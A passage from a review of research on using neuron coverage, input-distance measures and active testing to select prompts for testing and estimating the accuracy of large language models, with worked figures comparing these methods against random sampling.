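In 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared the coverage of ordinary prompts with that of hostile prompts, which are meant to make a model produce harmful text. They tested four open models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. Adding 500 hostile prompts to 1,500 ordinary ones raised NAC in the attention layers by an average of 15%, while adding 500 paraphrases of the ordinary prompts raised it by 3%. They did not test adding 500 new ordinary prompts on other subjects, which might also have raised coverage more than the paraphrases did. Zhou and colleagues proposed using coverage to put high-risk tests first and remove redundant ones.

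Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, started with a test set of harmful requests. On one benchmark, adding more requests of the same kind raised coverage on five neuron-level criteria by an average of 8.7%. Adding prompts that made the model fail raised it by 9.6%, and adding harmless, unrelated prompts raised it by 21.6%. On another benchmark, failure-causing prompts raised coverage by 12.9% and harmless ones by 43.3%.

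The two studies suggest that coverage rises when testers add prompts unlike those already in the set, whether they add hostile prompts to ordinary ones or ordinary prompts to hostile ones. Neither result means that testers can use coverage to identify prompts that will make the model fail.

Even a method that perfectly separates hostile prompts from ordinary ones may find fewer faults than random sampling. Suppose a pool has 900 ordinary prompts and 100 hostile ones, and the model fails on 5% of the ordinary ones. A team can judge 100 responses, and its method puts all the hostile prompts first.

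| Failure rate on hostile prompts | Faults found by testing hostile prompts first | Expected faults in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 7.5 |
| 2% | 2 | 4.7 |

A team that knows where its prompts came from can test the hostile ones first without measuring coverage. But if the model safely refuses nearly all of them, this order wastes most of the testing budget. The method also needs to rank prompts within each group, and a difference between the groups' averages doesn't show that it can.

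Wei and colleagues propose measuring coverage only along directions in the model's activations that are linked to safety, which they find using 100 harmful prompts. On the first benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised this coverage by only 0.8%. This is a clear improvement over counting neurons, although the result follows partly from deriving the measure from harmful prompts.

### Selection compared with random sampling

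LeCov comes closest to directly testing coverage-guided selection on generated text. Xie and colleagues used total ordering to select 5%, 10% or 15% of the pool for two sizes of Llama 2 and a related model, Vicuna. They compared nine criteria with random selection, DeepGini and two other uncertainty scores.

The results are mixed. Xie and colleagues report prediction errors, where lower is better, instead of fault counts. For Vicuna on trivia questions, the stricter any-token criterion averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.51 for random selection. On prompts that can lead to toxic text, the three neuron criteria did worse than random selection, with errors of 0.94 to 0.97 against about 0.84.

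The absolute and squared errors are identical on the toxicity data, which suggests that each test scored either 0 or 1. If so, the error is the share of selected prompts that did not produce toxic text. About 16% of randomly selected prompts would then have produced toxic text, compared with only 3% to 6% of those selected by the neuron criteria. Response length might explain some of these differences, which could easily be checked by comparing the criteria with a ranking by length.

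Yoon and colleagues tested a method that needs only the text of the inputs, so it works on closed models. They used 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with blanks for the input) on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The method repeatedly draws some candidates from the pool and selects the one farthest from the inputs it has already run. One version measures distance only to inputs the model answered correctly, so it can keep selecting inputs similar to known failures.

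The best distance measure was based on compression. Under this measure, two texts are close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. It raised the average APFD by 7.24 points over random selection, but results varied widely between tasks. On questions about following directions, APFD was 82.6, compared with 48.3 for random selection, while on logic puzzles with three objects it was 35.6, compared with 49.9. Like coverage, this method helps when unusual inputs are more likely to fail and hurts when they are less likely to.

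### Estimating accuracy with fewer judgements

Other researchers select prompts to estimate how often a language model is right. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a smaller model to decide which inputs to label. They found that this can work well without running the large model on the whole pool, which is one of the most compute-intensive steps in using uncertainty scores and coverage. *AcTracer* (2024) instead samples in several stages using the model's internal activations, so it doesn't work on closed models.

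In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to generated answers. They first tried averaging the entropy of each token's probabilities and correcting for the uneven sampling, but this did no better than random sampling. One reason is that a model's probabilities can be spread across several wordings of the same answer.

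Their solution is to run the small model ten times on each input and group its answers by meaning. If six answers mean Paris and four mean Lyon, the entropy is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67. If all ten mean Paris, it is 0, however the model words them. They then use stratified sampling, with five groups based on entropy. The number of labels for a group is proportional to

size of group × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

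where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so the most uncertain group can get at most 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times as many labels per input as the most certain. The method therefore favours likely faults only slightly.

Liu and colleagues tested this method on models including Qwen-3.5 and GPT-5.4. With 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate by up to 28% compared with random sampling, which makes the typical error 15% smaller. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. The benchmarks all had answers that a program could extract and check, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on essays or other long responses.
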